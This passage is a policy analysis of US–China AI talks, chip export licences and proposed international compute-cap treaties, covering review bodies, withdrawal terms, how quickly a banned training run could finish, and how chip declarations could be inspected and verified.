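On the same day, Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions. This would cover far more than the 2024 nuclear pledge. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement, and Centrum.cz found no specific military limits in the Chinese account. The governments would also have to decide which operations count and how much human involvement is enough, such as whether a commander could approve a whole operation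 or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The September arrangement set only one deadline, a November session of the AI dialogue, and it is unclear from public accounts whether the governments met it. As of 17 November, they had announced no separate date for the session. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, so they may have treated the summit as the session or held one privately alongside it. The accounts from The Straits Times, Global Times and VOA describe the leaders' discussion of AI but no meeting of the dialogue itself.

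The two countries also had to handle a dispute over chips in the week of the summit. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in third countries. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reported that China's Commerce Ministry considered the rule a violation of the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of export curbs on some critical minerals, when it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse.

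Greer had excluded export controls from the September talks, so the AI dialogue was an unlikely place to settle the matter. Beijing seemed to be relying on Xi's relationship with Trump, whom he was due to meet again in December. That may have helped contain this dispute, but a compute treaty would raise many smaller questions, such as how to count a new chip, and presidents could not settle all of them in person.

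### What the two governments resist

American officials object to slowing AI development and to international control. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He also ruled out opening American technology to China while the United States was ahead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported.

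These objections affect different parts of an agreement. A refusal to slow down rules out a binding cap on training. Opposition to global governance rules out an international secretariat but not a commission of American and Chinese officials, and Trump's "joint guardrails" were to be bilateral. His reluctance to share technology might also make detailed declarations hard to agree on. But Bessent said in September that it was "very important" for the two leading AI powers to become more transparent to each other.

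Chinese leaders speak more warmly of common rules. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role. But in the same remarks Wang also spoke of developing AI together, and the limits he publicly supported did not cover the pace of training. In the Chinese record of the September talks, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". In practice, this would mean fewer chip controls. China's support for global rules is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a slowdown.

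### Conditions in the chip deals

The United States has leverage over Gulf states because it decides whether chips can be exported to them. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI partnership and plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary deal would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Emirati AI company. The governments' public commitments were less precise. The Emirates would align its national security rules with American ones and protect American technology against diversion, and data-centre operators would check who their customers were.

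The first large approvals for the Gulf companies themselves were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each company's full allotment equals about 88,000 H100s, at roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. Running at full rated speed, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days.

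The department required both companies to meet strict security and reporting conditions. Its announcement did not specify what they had to report, how often, or how officials would check. That month the United States and Saudi Arabia also signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which promised the kingdom access to American systems and protection of the technology from foreign influence.

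An export licence provides some follow-up without a joint institution. The companies must report to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers the licences. If Humain moved chips to an unapproved site, the bureau could suspend the licence or refuse the next one. It would not need Saudi Arabia's agreement to find a breach, as it might in a joint commission that required both governments' consent. This works because the arrangement is one-sided, and Saudi Arabia gets no corresponding right to inspect chips in Texas. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept such terms from the other.

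The supplier also loses some leverage after delivery. Once the 35,000 chips are in Riyadh, American officials can threaten to withhold future shipments and support, but they cannot easily take the chips back. The public cannot judge how well the conditions work, because American law generally keeps export licence information confidential. Neither a company's reports nor the bureau's findings have to be published.

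The same approach covers some sales to China, but a threat to withhold chips has little force if the buyer is ready to do without them. TechRadar reported that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced processor Chinese buyers could obtain under American licences, but that few were ordering it. Bessent attributed this to China's attempt to build its own chips. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, and he acknowledged that China could make its own.

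Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI, has more members and less specific duties. The United States and partners including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India joined early in 2026. The signatories intend to cooperate on minerals, chip manufacturing, energy and data centres, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration sets no quantity of chips for any member and does not provide for inspections. A member could neglect most of it without clearly breaching it, so a compliance committee would have little to review.

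### A maritime model for AI incidents

Godek and Elmgren offer a fuller design for the US–China channel in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They propose a standing body that would first agree on definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents. It would routinely share information, including on domestic rules, and set procedures for incident notifications. After an incident, the two governments would consult and review what had happened.

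The governments would introduce the body in phases, and a coordinating group under appointed representatives would run it. Its subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, so the dialogue would not depend on trade officials. Their involvement matters most in the first hours after an incident, when the facts are likely to be in a company's logs. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

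Shared definitions would fill the most obvious gap in the September arrangement, and the review after each incident would let the governments correct them with experience. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold it back. Because the design doesn't cap training, it is easier to accept, but it also doesn't address the verification problem.

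Godek and Elmgren base the structure on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the American and Chinese defence ministries signed in January 1998 to reduce the danger of accidents between their ships and aircraft. The MMCA provides for annual meetings, working groups, and special meetings when either side has an urgent concern. It does not set rules for how a pilot should intercept another aircraft, and neither side can compel the other to attend meetings.

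On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the 24 American crew members for eleven days. Embassies and foreign ministries handled the crisis. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting on the accident under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) until September, on Guam. The MMCA therefore did little during the emergency, when an AI incident channel would be most needed.

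Political disputes also interrupted the meetings. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not appear for a scheduled session. American commanders accused it of ignoring the agreement, while the Chinese navy said the Americans had tried to impose their own agenda. In August 2022 China cancelled the MMCA meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The working group met again in Honolulu in April 2024, for the first time since December 2021, and then about every six months through November 2025.

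Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, stays narrow and offers both sides something of value. The MMCA supports this view, having lasted more than 25 years. But its meetings stopped when relations were at their worst, partly because cancelling a meeting is an easy way to protest. A government that walked out would lose some information and goodwill, but no chips or legal rights.

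Obligations would have given each side something to lose, though they would not have guaranteed attendance, since states also suspend binding treaties. In 2014 the two defence ministries took a step towards obligations by agreeing non-binding rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, which they later extended to the air. Officers could then discuss whether a particular manoeuvre had followed an agreed rule. The AI dialogue has no such rules yet, and a common definition of a reportable incident would be a modest start.

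In the table below, "none published" leaves open the possibility of private terms.

| Arrangement | Administration | Reporting | Verification | Implementation review | Revision and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | One meeting of officials | No duty | None | No second round announced | None |
| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | He and Bessent | Exchange of views | None published | Session due in November; unconfirmed | None published |
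| US–China incident channel, 2026 | No published staff or start date | Prompt warnings; no published trigger or form | None published | None published | None published |
| Understanding on humans in military decisions, 2026 | None published | None published | None published | None published | None published |
| G42 and Humain licences, 2025 | US Commerce Department | Companies report to the department; details not public | By the department; methods not public | By the department; no joint review announced | The department can suspend or refuse licences |
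| Pax Silica, 2025 | Member governments | No declarations of chips | No inspections | No compliance review | No disputes procedure |
| MMCA, 1998 | Two defence ministries | Discussion of incidents and safety | No inspections | Annual meetings and working groups | Special meetings; attendance cannot be enforced |
| IAPS proposal | Coordinating group and subgroups | Routine sharing and incident notices | No training limit to verify | Joint review after incidents | Consultation between the governments |

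## What review bodies do proposed AI treaties contain, and could they act in time?

Neither the US–China dialogue nor the Gulf chip licences created a joint body that can change a limit or decide whether a party has breached it. Several researchers have drafted agreements that would create one. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed and would cap training compute at 10^24 FLOP. An Executive Council of governments would direct the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body of specialists, led by a Director-General, would run it.

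### The council and the technical body

The United States and China would be the council's only members at first. They would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the Director-General and approve inspections of suspected sites. The council would decide by consensus, so any member could block a decision, and each member could also veto decisions of the technical body. Selected other governments could join the council's debates and see sensitive information, but not vote. Only council members would fund the regular budget, although many other countries would belong to the agreement.

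The technical body has seven divisions, one each for tracking chips from the factory, checking what owners use them for, classifying restricted research, collecting declarations and intelligence, carrying out technical reviews, finance, and legal matters. The technical reviews are the most relevant to the thresholds, because staff can test models that developers trained within the limits and learn what a given amount of compute achieves that year.

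The Director-General serves four years, renewable once, and can make some changes alone. If testers found that a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a legal amount, could do much of an AI researcher's job, the Director-General could immediately lower the cap to 10^23 without asking either government. The same power covers the size of cluster that owners must declare and the boundaries of restricted research, but only where waiting would create a security risk. The new limit lasts thirty days. The old limit then returns unless the council approves the change, which requires the approval of both the United States and China.

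The draft leaves open whether a council member could use its general veto to cancel the change before the thirty days are up, and whether the Director-General could reissue the change as soon as it expires. Negotiators would have to settle both points, because an immediate veto would make the emergency power of little use, and unlimited renewal would make a temporary change permanent.

### From a complaint to the use of force

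Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a party that suspects another of, for example, holding an undeclared cluster can notify that country's government, the Director-General and the council. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for a reply, and the dispute timetable in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal ran to weeks. The complaining party can ask the council to settle the matter or approve an inspection if the explanation does not satisfy it. If the council approves an inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours.

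These deadlines apply to the accused state, but the council has no deadline for deciding whether to send inspectors and could take a month. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

The consensus rule makes this procedure much stronger against small countries than against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The council can inspect a warehouse in a third country if the United States and China agree, but it needs the American vote to inspect one in Nevada or to rule that the United States broke the agreement.

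If the council is deadlocked, parties can still take Protective Actions, which include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them without the council's permission if it has credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. It should try sanctions or the UN Security Council first, except in an emergency. It must also publish a statement of what it is attacking and when it will stop. The other parties promise in advance not to treat a justified action as aggression.

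The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise disproportionate ones, but if the state that acted sits on the council, it can block that finding too. Scher and colleagues include the article because they think deterrence works better when the consequences are explicit. That may be true for a small country with a hidden cluster, but between two nuclear powers the threat is hard to believe and dangerous to carry out. If the council deadlocks, there is also no joint inspection, which might have shown that the suspicion was mistaken.

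### Amending the agreement and leaving it

The council can amend the agreement by consensus, and amendments take effect once its members agree. It must send proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, and other governments may suggest their own. A country such as India or France, if it joined without a council seat, would be bound by changes it had not voted on.

Under the draft treaty, all parties would meet at a review conference every three years to assess how the treaty is working. The draft gives this conference no power to change anything. If progress is threefold each year, the cap would be out of date by a factor of 27 by the next conference. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter. In their design, the technical body adjusts thresholds between conferences.

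The agreement has no end date. A party may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition found in older arms treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its declared chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues say these exit duties go beyond any they readily found in earlier treaties.

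### Yearly conferences, chip suppliers and expert panels

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP but leaves most of the institutions to be created later. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. They would also negotiate in good faith to create an agency that verifies compliance and adjusts the thresholds. Until that agency exists, nobody has clear power to change the cap, because the text contains no voting rule for the yearly conference. The treaty needs only two ratifications to enter into force, so two governments could start quickly, but either could then stall the talks on the agency.

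Miotti relies on national governments to handle emergencies. Each must prepare and regularly test a plan to stop a training run before it crosses the cap or immediately afterwards, and a hotline connects the leaders. This would work well against a reckless company, which its own government can shut down without consulting anyone, but it would do little about a run that the government itself ordered. Parties are to report suspected cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

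*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions that would regulate large training runs without banning them. The first, an International AI Agency, would write safety standards, monitor whether states follow them and help spread the benefits of AI. It would develop in five stages, starting with model tests by national AI safety institutes and ending with trial inspections of data centres. Under the second, a Secure Chips Agreement, exporting states would refuse to supply large quantities of the newest chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. A country could resume buying them once it complied again.

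Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China, because of general hostility, China's objection to chip export controls and fears of espionage. The companies that dominate the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so this group could punish a breach without the offender's consent. But China would not have accepted any limit.

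Withholding chips also works slowly. Belfield argues that the newest chips are hard to stockpile because better ones replace them within months or years. A cut-off would therefore hurt a country's AI companies over time, but it would not stop a training run on chips they had already installed.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail what a reviewer should do at a meeting. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" would combine limits built into hardware, chip tracking and legal controls to prevent training above a compute threshold. A panel of experts would meet regularly to revise the threshold, and regulators could change it quickly. The panel could use a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model.

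That rule is simple enough for officials to apply, but one model tuned to do well on the tests could trigger a reduction that the underlying progress did not justify. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a large safety margin until the tests improve. They do not specify which tests the panel should use.

### Deciding when a limit should end

All these designs need a way to loosen the limit if AI becomes safer. Scher and colleagues mention possible grounds, such as a research field with years of success in making AI systems do what their developers intend, but their articles contain no test for it. None of the older treaties Finke surveyed, which include the main nuclear treaties and the Paris Agreement on climate, contains a condition for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early.

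Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the condition captures whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper.
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: governments keep a plausible way out if their view of AI changes.
- *Verifiability*: everyone can tell when the parties have met the condition, from evidence that all of them trust.
- *Precedent*: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

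He orders the list by importance, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it.

He then grades seven types of condition. A treaty with no relaxation condition is easy to verify but leaves states little sovereignty. A fixed time limit is also easy to verify and has good precedent, but the date doesn't reflect the level of risk, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race. Withdrawal for extraordinary events protects sovereignty best but scores low on accuracy and verifiability.

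The parties could also relax the limit after a period without AI-related incidents. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose, and that a lack of incidents under restrictions is weak evidence about what would happen without them. Alternatively, the parties could keep the limit until they have created a single global AI project, but then any state required to join could keep the limit in force by staying out.

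Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only type Finke rates high on accuracy, but it is hard to measure. He describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and no single tester obtained harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limit on the basis of the first result would have been premature.

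The last type lets the parties specify the condition later, and Finke bases his recommendation on it. The limit would apply from the start and expire after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI systems outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

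| Proposal | Who decides | How often the parties review the rules | Who can block a change | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China; Director-General alone for thirty days | Every three years; technical changes at any time | United States or China | Extraordinary events; 12 months' notice; surrender of chip clusters |
| Miotti | Yearly conference, later an agency | At least yearly | No voting rule | Extraordinary events; 6 months' notice |
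| Belfield | Agency sets standards; exporting states withhold chips | No fixed interval | No voting rule | No exit rule; states outside lose access to the newest chips |
| Finke | Signatories, on proposals from a new organisation | After five years, with a possible two-year extension | Any signatory, unless the treaty names a smaller group | Extraordinary events; 4 months' notice |

If the United States and China deadlock under MIRI's draft, the cap stays at its existing level, but if Finke's signatories deadlock after five years and reject an extension, the cap ends. A government that wanted to end the cap under Finke's terms would therefore only have to refuse every proposal until the deadline, and the others would have to offer it something in return for continuing.

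### Four months' notice

Finke bases the notice period on how long it takes to build a data centre. He imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. A member that wants to stay ahead must be free of the limit by the time the data centre is ready. The fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. Finke chooses four months. In a study he cites, about 28% of 86 international agreements had a notice period of that length or shorter.

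If the newcomer's build takes four months, the member keeps pace only if it discovers the project on the first day and gives notice at once. If satellites reveal the site after six weeks, the newcomer can train for six weeks before the member may respond. If the build takes twelve months, the member could wait eight months before giving notice and still keep pace.

The calculation also depends on Finke's high cap, which is roughly the compute that one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, the newcomer could reach it in about a month with 1,000 H100s. Those chips draw about 0.7 megawatts, and the newcomer could probably rent space for them in an existing building, in which case there would be no construction to warn the member.

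Four months' notice also looks short for the parties that stay. A cap on training runs does not stop a member from building data centres, so a government could finish a large one, give notice and start training above the cap on the day the notice expired. Rivals with idle capacity could respond in time, but a rival that had to build a gigawatt site would be at least eight months late.

The twelve-month notice period in MIRI's draft treaty is meant to protect the remaining parties, because a withdrawing state must give up its clusters before it leaves. But a government that wants to leave so it can race ahead in AI is unlikely to surrender its chips first. It would probably ignore the withdrawal procedure, in which case the length of the notice period would not matter.

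### How quickly a breach can be over

To stop a forbidden training run, a committee has to act before the run ends. The time a run takes is:

t = C / (n × s × u)

Here C is the training compute, n is the number of H100-equivalents and s is the speed of each, 989 trillion FLOP per second. The utilisation, u, is the share of that speed that the developer achieves. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about five years on 16 H100-equivalents, 29 days on 1,000, three days on 10,000 and seven hours on 100,000.

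Scher and colleagues' estimates are 2.5 times shorter because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. They calculate that the run would take 11.7 days on 1,000 H100-equivalents and 1.2 days on 10,000.

A training run on 16 chips would take five years, so almost any committee would have time to act before it ended, even the review conference, which meets every three years. A cluster that small would be hard to find, but few developers would start a run that long because better methods would overtake it.

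With 1,000 chips, whether an inspector arrives before the run ends depends on how soon somebody notices it. The draft's complaint procedure allows five days for an explanation and one for access, so an inspector could reach the site six days after a complaint if the council decided instantly. The complaint would have to arrive in the first 23 days of a 29-day run, or in the first five or six days of the faster one. A party can also request an inspection straight away, which saves the five days but still requires the council's consent.

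A committee that met once a month would do worse. If a rival noticed the 29-day run after a week, there would be about a three in four chance of a scheduled meeting before the run ended. For the 11.7-day run, the chance would be about one in six. The committee would still have to reach a decision at that meeting and get somebody to carry it out.

A training run on 10,000 chips can finish in three days, before the accused state is required to explain it. Even if a rival detected it as soon as it started, a review body that meets monthly would have only a one-in-ten chance of meeting before the run ended.

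The Director-General's emergency power is useful against runs that are still legal but have become dangerous. It does not help in any of these cases, because the run is already illegal. Even against a legal run, the developer can wait for the lower cap to lapse. If the council does not confirm the cap, a company with 10,000 chips could start on day thirty-one and finish on day thirty-four.

Officials are more likely to act in time at declared sites. Under the draft, any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. The technical body can also order a pause if monitoring shows worrying capabilities, and a party that discovers an illegal run must halt it. None of these measures requires a council meeting, so they could stop a company, or a laboratory acting without its government's knowledge, within hours, but they could not stop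 a government that expelled the inspectors.

The time to act against a hidden site is before training starts. Gathering more than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site is already a breach, and diverting and installing the chips may take months. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies can find clusters of 10,000 fairly easily but are unsure about clusters of 1,000. The largest clusters, which can finish a training run before anyone meets, are therefore also the easiest to find in advance. The worst case for a committee is probably a site of one or two thousand chips, which is hard to find and finishes training within weeks.

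A low cap also gives a council more time to act. Scher and colleagues set theirs below the level at which they expect danger from current methods. A violator with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours but would need another four weeks to reach 10^26, about the scale of today's largest runs. A council that could not stop the run from passing the cap might still interrupt it before it grew that large. As training methods improve, dangerous capabilities will require less compute, and the council will have less time.

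Once a training run is complete, a committee can only respond to it. It can take away chips, call for sanctions or demand that the developer delete the model. The inspected state may claim to have deleted the model but keep a copy, since a trained model is a set of files and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

Some proposed chips could restrict a training run faster than a committee could. Belfield describes chips that start a large run only after every party has approved it cryptographically, and others that slow down or stop unless their certificate is regularly renewed. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tamper-proof limits on the amount of computation. With such chips, the parties would approve a run before it began, so its speed would no longer matter.

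These features still need research and would have to be present in enough of the world's chips. The parties would also have to decide who controls the features. MIRI's draft lists remote deactivation as a possible verification method but gives control of it to the council, where a government could veto the shutdown of its own chips.

### Whether two powers should hold a veto

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China control because no limit would work without both. They estimate that if only American companies stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Each government would be giving up work it considers vital to national security, and neither is likely to let a foreign majority set the terms. With only two members, a majority would also require both to agree. The alternatives to consensus are to let one government overrule the other or to give a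 third party the deciding vote.

The veto also has practical advantages. Two governments can agree to change a numerical limit faster than 190 can. A US president under pressure from AI companies could not raise the cap without China's agreement, and a Director-General sympathetic to one government could not permanently tighten the rules against the other. A veto can block a joint verdict, but both governments would still have the evidence, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to them and each runs its own intelligence effort.

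However, either government can block changes to the rules, and a fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive every year as algorithms improve. The government that expects to gain more from better algorithms has a reason to refuse every reduction. It can stall by asking for another study or by making its consent depend on concessions over tariffs or Taiwan, without arguing against the limit or breaking it.

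A deadlock could also disable the technical body, because both governments must approve its budget and its Director-General. The draft provides no acting head if they cannot agree on a successor when a term ends, so no one could use the emergency power, which belongs to the Director-General alone. Inspectors from both countries at training sites must also approve each run above 10^22 FLOP, so either government could hold up ordinary commercial projects in the other.

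Other countries have their own objection, which is that they would have to declare their clusters and accept amendments they had no vote on, while the two members with the most chips could block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect some powerful states to join only if it suits their interests. They leave the council's membership open to negotiation, but each new member with the same rights would add another veto.

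The two governments probably would not sign an agreement without a veto, but the veto does not have to cover every decision. Negotiators could agree that if the council deadlocks, last year's budget continues and a deputy takes over. They could write a yearly reduction of the cap into the treaty, so that both governments would have to agree to stop it. An emergency change could also stay in force until both voted to end it.

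Washington and Beijing would find a fixed reduction easier to accept than an inspection that goes ahead over the inspected state's objection. Before signing, each government can calculate what it would give up under a fixed reduction, but it cannot know which building a rival will want to enter.

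## What would parties report, and how could the reports be checked?

Most proposals for limiting compute begin with declarations, because a council can judge a suspected breach only if it knows what the accused government claimed to have. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to file a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Parties would update it at least every 90 days.

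### What a declaration would contain

A hypothetical entry might list 4,096 H100s at a site near Reno, Nevada, their serial numbers, their owner (company A), the customer renting them (company B), and the changes since the last register (96 chips added and 12 destroyed). Scher and colleagues do not ask for the owner or the customer, but both would be useful because inspectors need to know who can let them in, and the customer may be the one training a model.

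No single organisation knows all of this. The chipmaker knows which serial numbers it shipped and to whom. The cloud company, which rents out computing capacity, knows where the machines are and who uses them. The government collects both sets of records, compares them and is responsible for the result. A company that wants to hide chips then needs its supplier to falsify its records of the same shipment. The comparison helps less when one government has power over both companies. American officials could check China's declared Nvidia chips against Nvidia's sales records, but they would have no such records for chips that Huawei made and sold within China.

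In the table below, the 90-day and 14-day periods, the destruction certificates and the advance reports on training come from Scher and colleagues. The other entries show one way to complete the scheme.

| Item | Who supplies it | Routine filing | Changes that need faster notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type and speed | Chipmaker | Before a new model goes on sale | An upgrade that raises a chip's speed |
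| Serial number | Chipmaker, then site operator | On leaving the factory, then every 90 days | A missing or duplicate number |
| Quantity and location | Site operator | Every 90 days | Theft or loss |
| Owner and main customers | Cloud company or site operator | Every 90 days | Sale of a whole cluster |
| Links between machines | Site operator | Every 90 days | Joining two clusters into one |
| Transfers | Governments of sender and receiver | 14 days in advance | An emergency move |
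| Retirements | Site operator, with an inspector present | Certificate on destruction | None |
| Training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Developer, with confirmation from the cloud company | Before the run starts | A run that exceeds its declared size, or an unreported run |

A register filed every 90 days would be too slow by itself. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so a company could move chips to another building, train a banned model and return them before the next filing. Scher and colleagues therefore require the technical body's approval for every transfer and let inspectors watch the move. They also count broken chips as working until an inspector has seen them destroyed. Without that rule, a party could write off 500 good chips as scrap and keep them.

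The report on a training run would be much more intrusive than the register. It would include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Developers often adjust a run during training, so the technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance, and developers would report each change as they made it.

The first register is the hardest to compile, because many owners have never had to report their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could start with the largest sites, declaring data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could then start work early, but a government would also have more time to hide its smaller clusters.

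### Correct entries and complete lists

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. If a party declares 40 data centres, the declaration is incorrect if any of them holds or does something other than what the party stated, and incomplete if the party has a data centre it did not declare.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at the research organisation RAND, bases its framework on the same division. For declared computing, a verifier has to confirm that models came from the training runs their developers described, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, the verifier has to account for all the time on known machines and then show that nobody has hidden other machines. The framework is designed for activity on thousands of chips over several months, so it offers less help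 with a secret cluster of twenty chips.

Nuclear inspectors learned from failure that they need to check whether a state's declarations are complete. States in the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure it and monitor where it is kept. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) says the original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments responded with stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, that make it easier to inspect places a state has not declared.

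Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of the nuclear system. That is encouraging, but there were only a few known attempts to cheat, and others might have succeeded without being detected.

### Checking the entries

Inspectors can check a chip register with little new technology by visiting a site, counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with the register. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors then install cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. They judge that such inspections could start immediately if governments granted access. The IAEA already monitors nuclear facilities this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

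Inspectors do not have to visit every site. Suppose the parties have declared 500 sites, 10 of which have false entries. Inspectors choose 60 at random and always recognise a false entry when they visit. The chance that they find at least one is:

P = 1 − (440/500) × (439/499) × … × (431/491) ≈ 0.72

The first false site escapes if it is among the 440 that inspectors skip. For the second to escape as well, it must be among the 439 other skipped sites out of the remaining 499, and so on to the tenth. With N declared sites, K false entries and n visits, the general formula is:

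P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b sites from a.

A 72% chance of being caught may deter a government that has a lot to lose. Inspectors would have to visit about 130 sites to raise it to 95%. They could also visit a new random sample of 60 sites every quarter, which would raise the chance of finding at least one false entry within a year to above 99%, provided the owners do not correct the entries in the meantime.

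The chance of detecting at least one false entry in one round drops to about 46% if inspectors recognise only half of the false entries at the sites they visit, and to 12% if a government makes one large false entry instead of ten small ones. Inspectors should therefore visit the largest sites more often than a purely random draw would select them.

These figures cover only the 500 sites on the list. Inspectors cannot select a site that a government left off the list, so the 72% figure is the same whether there are no secret sites or fifty. Inspectors could visit all 500 and still know nothing about unlisted sites. A government planning to cheat would therefore probably omit a site rather than misdescribe one.

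### Checking what the chips are doing

A correct count of chips does not show what they are running. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a record of what its chips do. Inspectors test the record and then assess whether the chip time it does not explain is long enough for a violation.

A site with 1,000 H100s provides 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can match 95% of that time to work they have checked, the other 108,000 chip-hours are enough for about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is too little for a banned run of 10^24 FLOP, but the developer could still have hidden a run above 10^22 FLOP, which it had a duty to report. To rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of the time. Seven such sites, each with 5% of its time unexplained, could together have completed a banned run.

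Inspectors could test the operator's record by repeating a sample of the declared work on other machines and comparing the results. They could also attach devices to a cluster to measure its power use or to read the data that passes between chips. Baker and colleagues think operators could fit some of these devices to existing machines. The devices would still need secure enclosures, and researchers have not solved the problem of recognising code written to imitate an innocent workload.

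Another method limits the chips' outside connections so that inspectors have less to check. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large sets of corrections to the model's internal values, while answering users' questions requires much less traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything outside. The group could send text to users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart expected this setup to require physical access to the machines but only minor changes to existing technology. The parties would have to lower the outside link's permitted speed if developers found a training method that needed less traffic.

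Chipmakers could also build the checks into the chip, which might record its own activity in a form the owner cannot alter. Baker and colleagues expect built-in checks to give the most precise results eventually. At present, the parties would have to trust the supplier, and some existing chips might need replacing. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around both built-in features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

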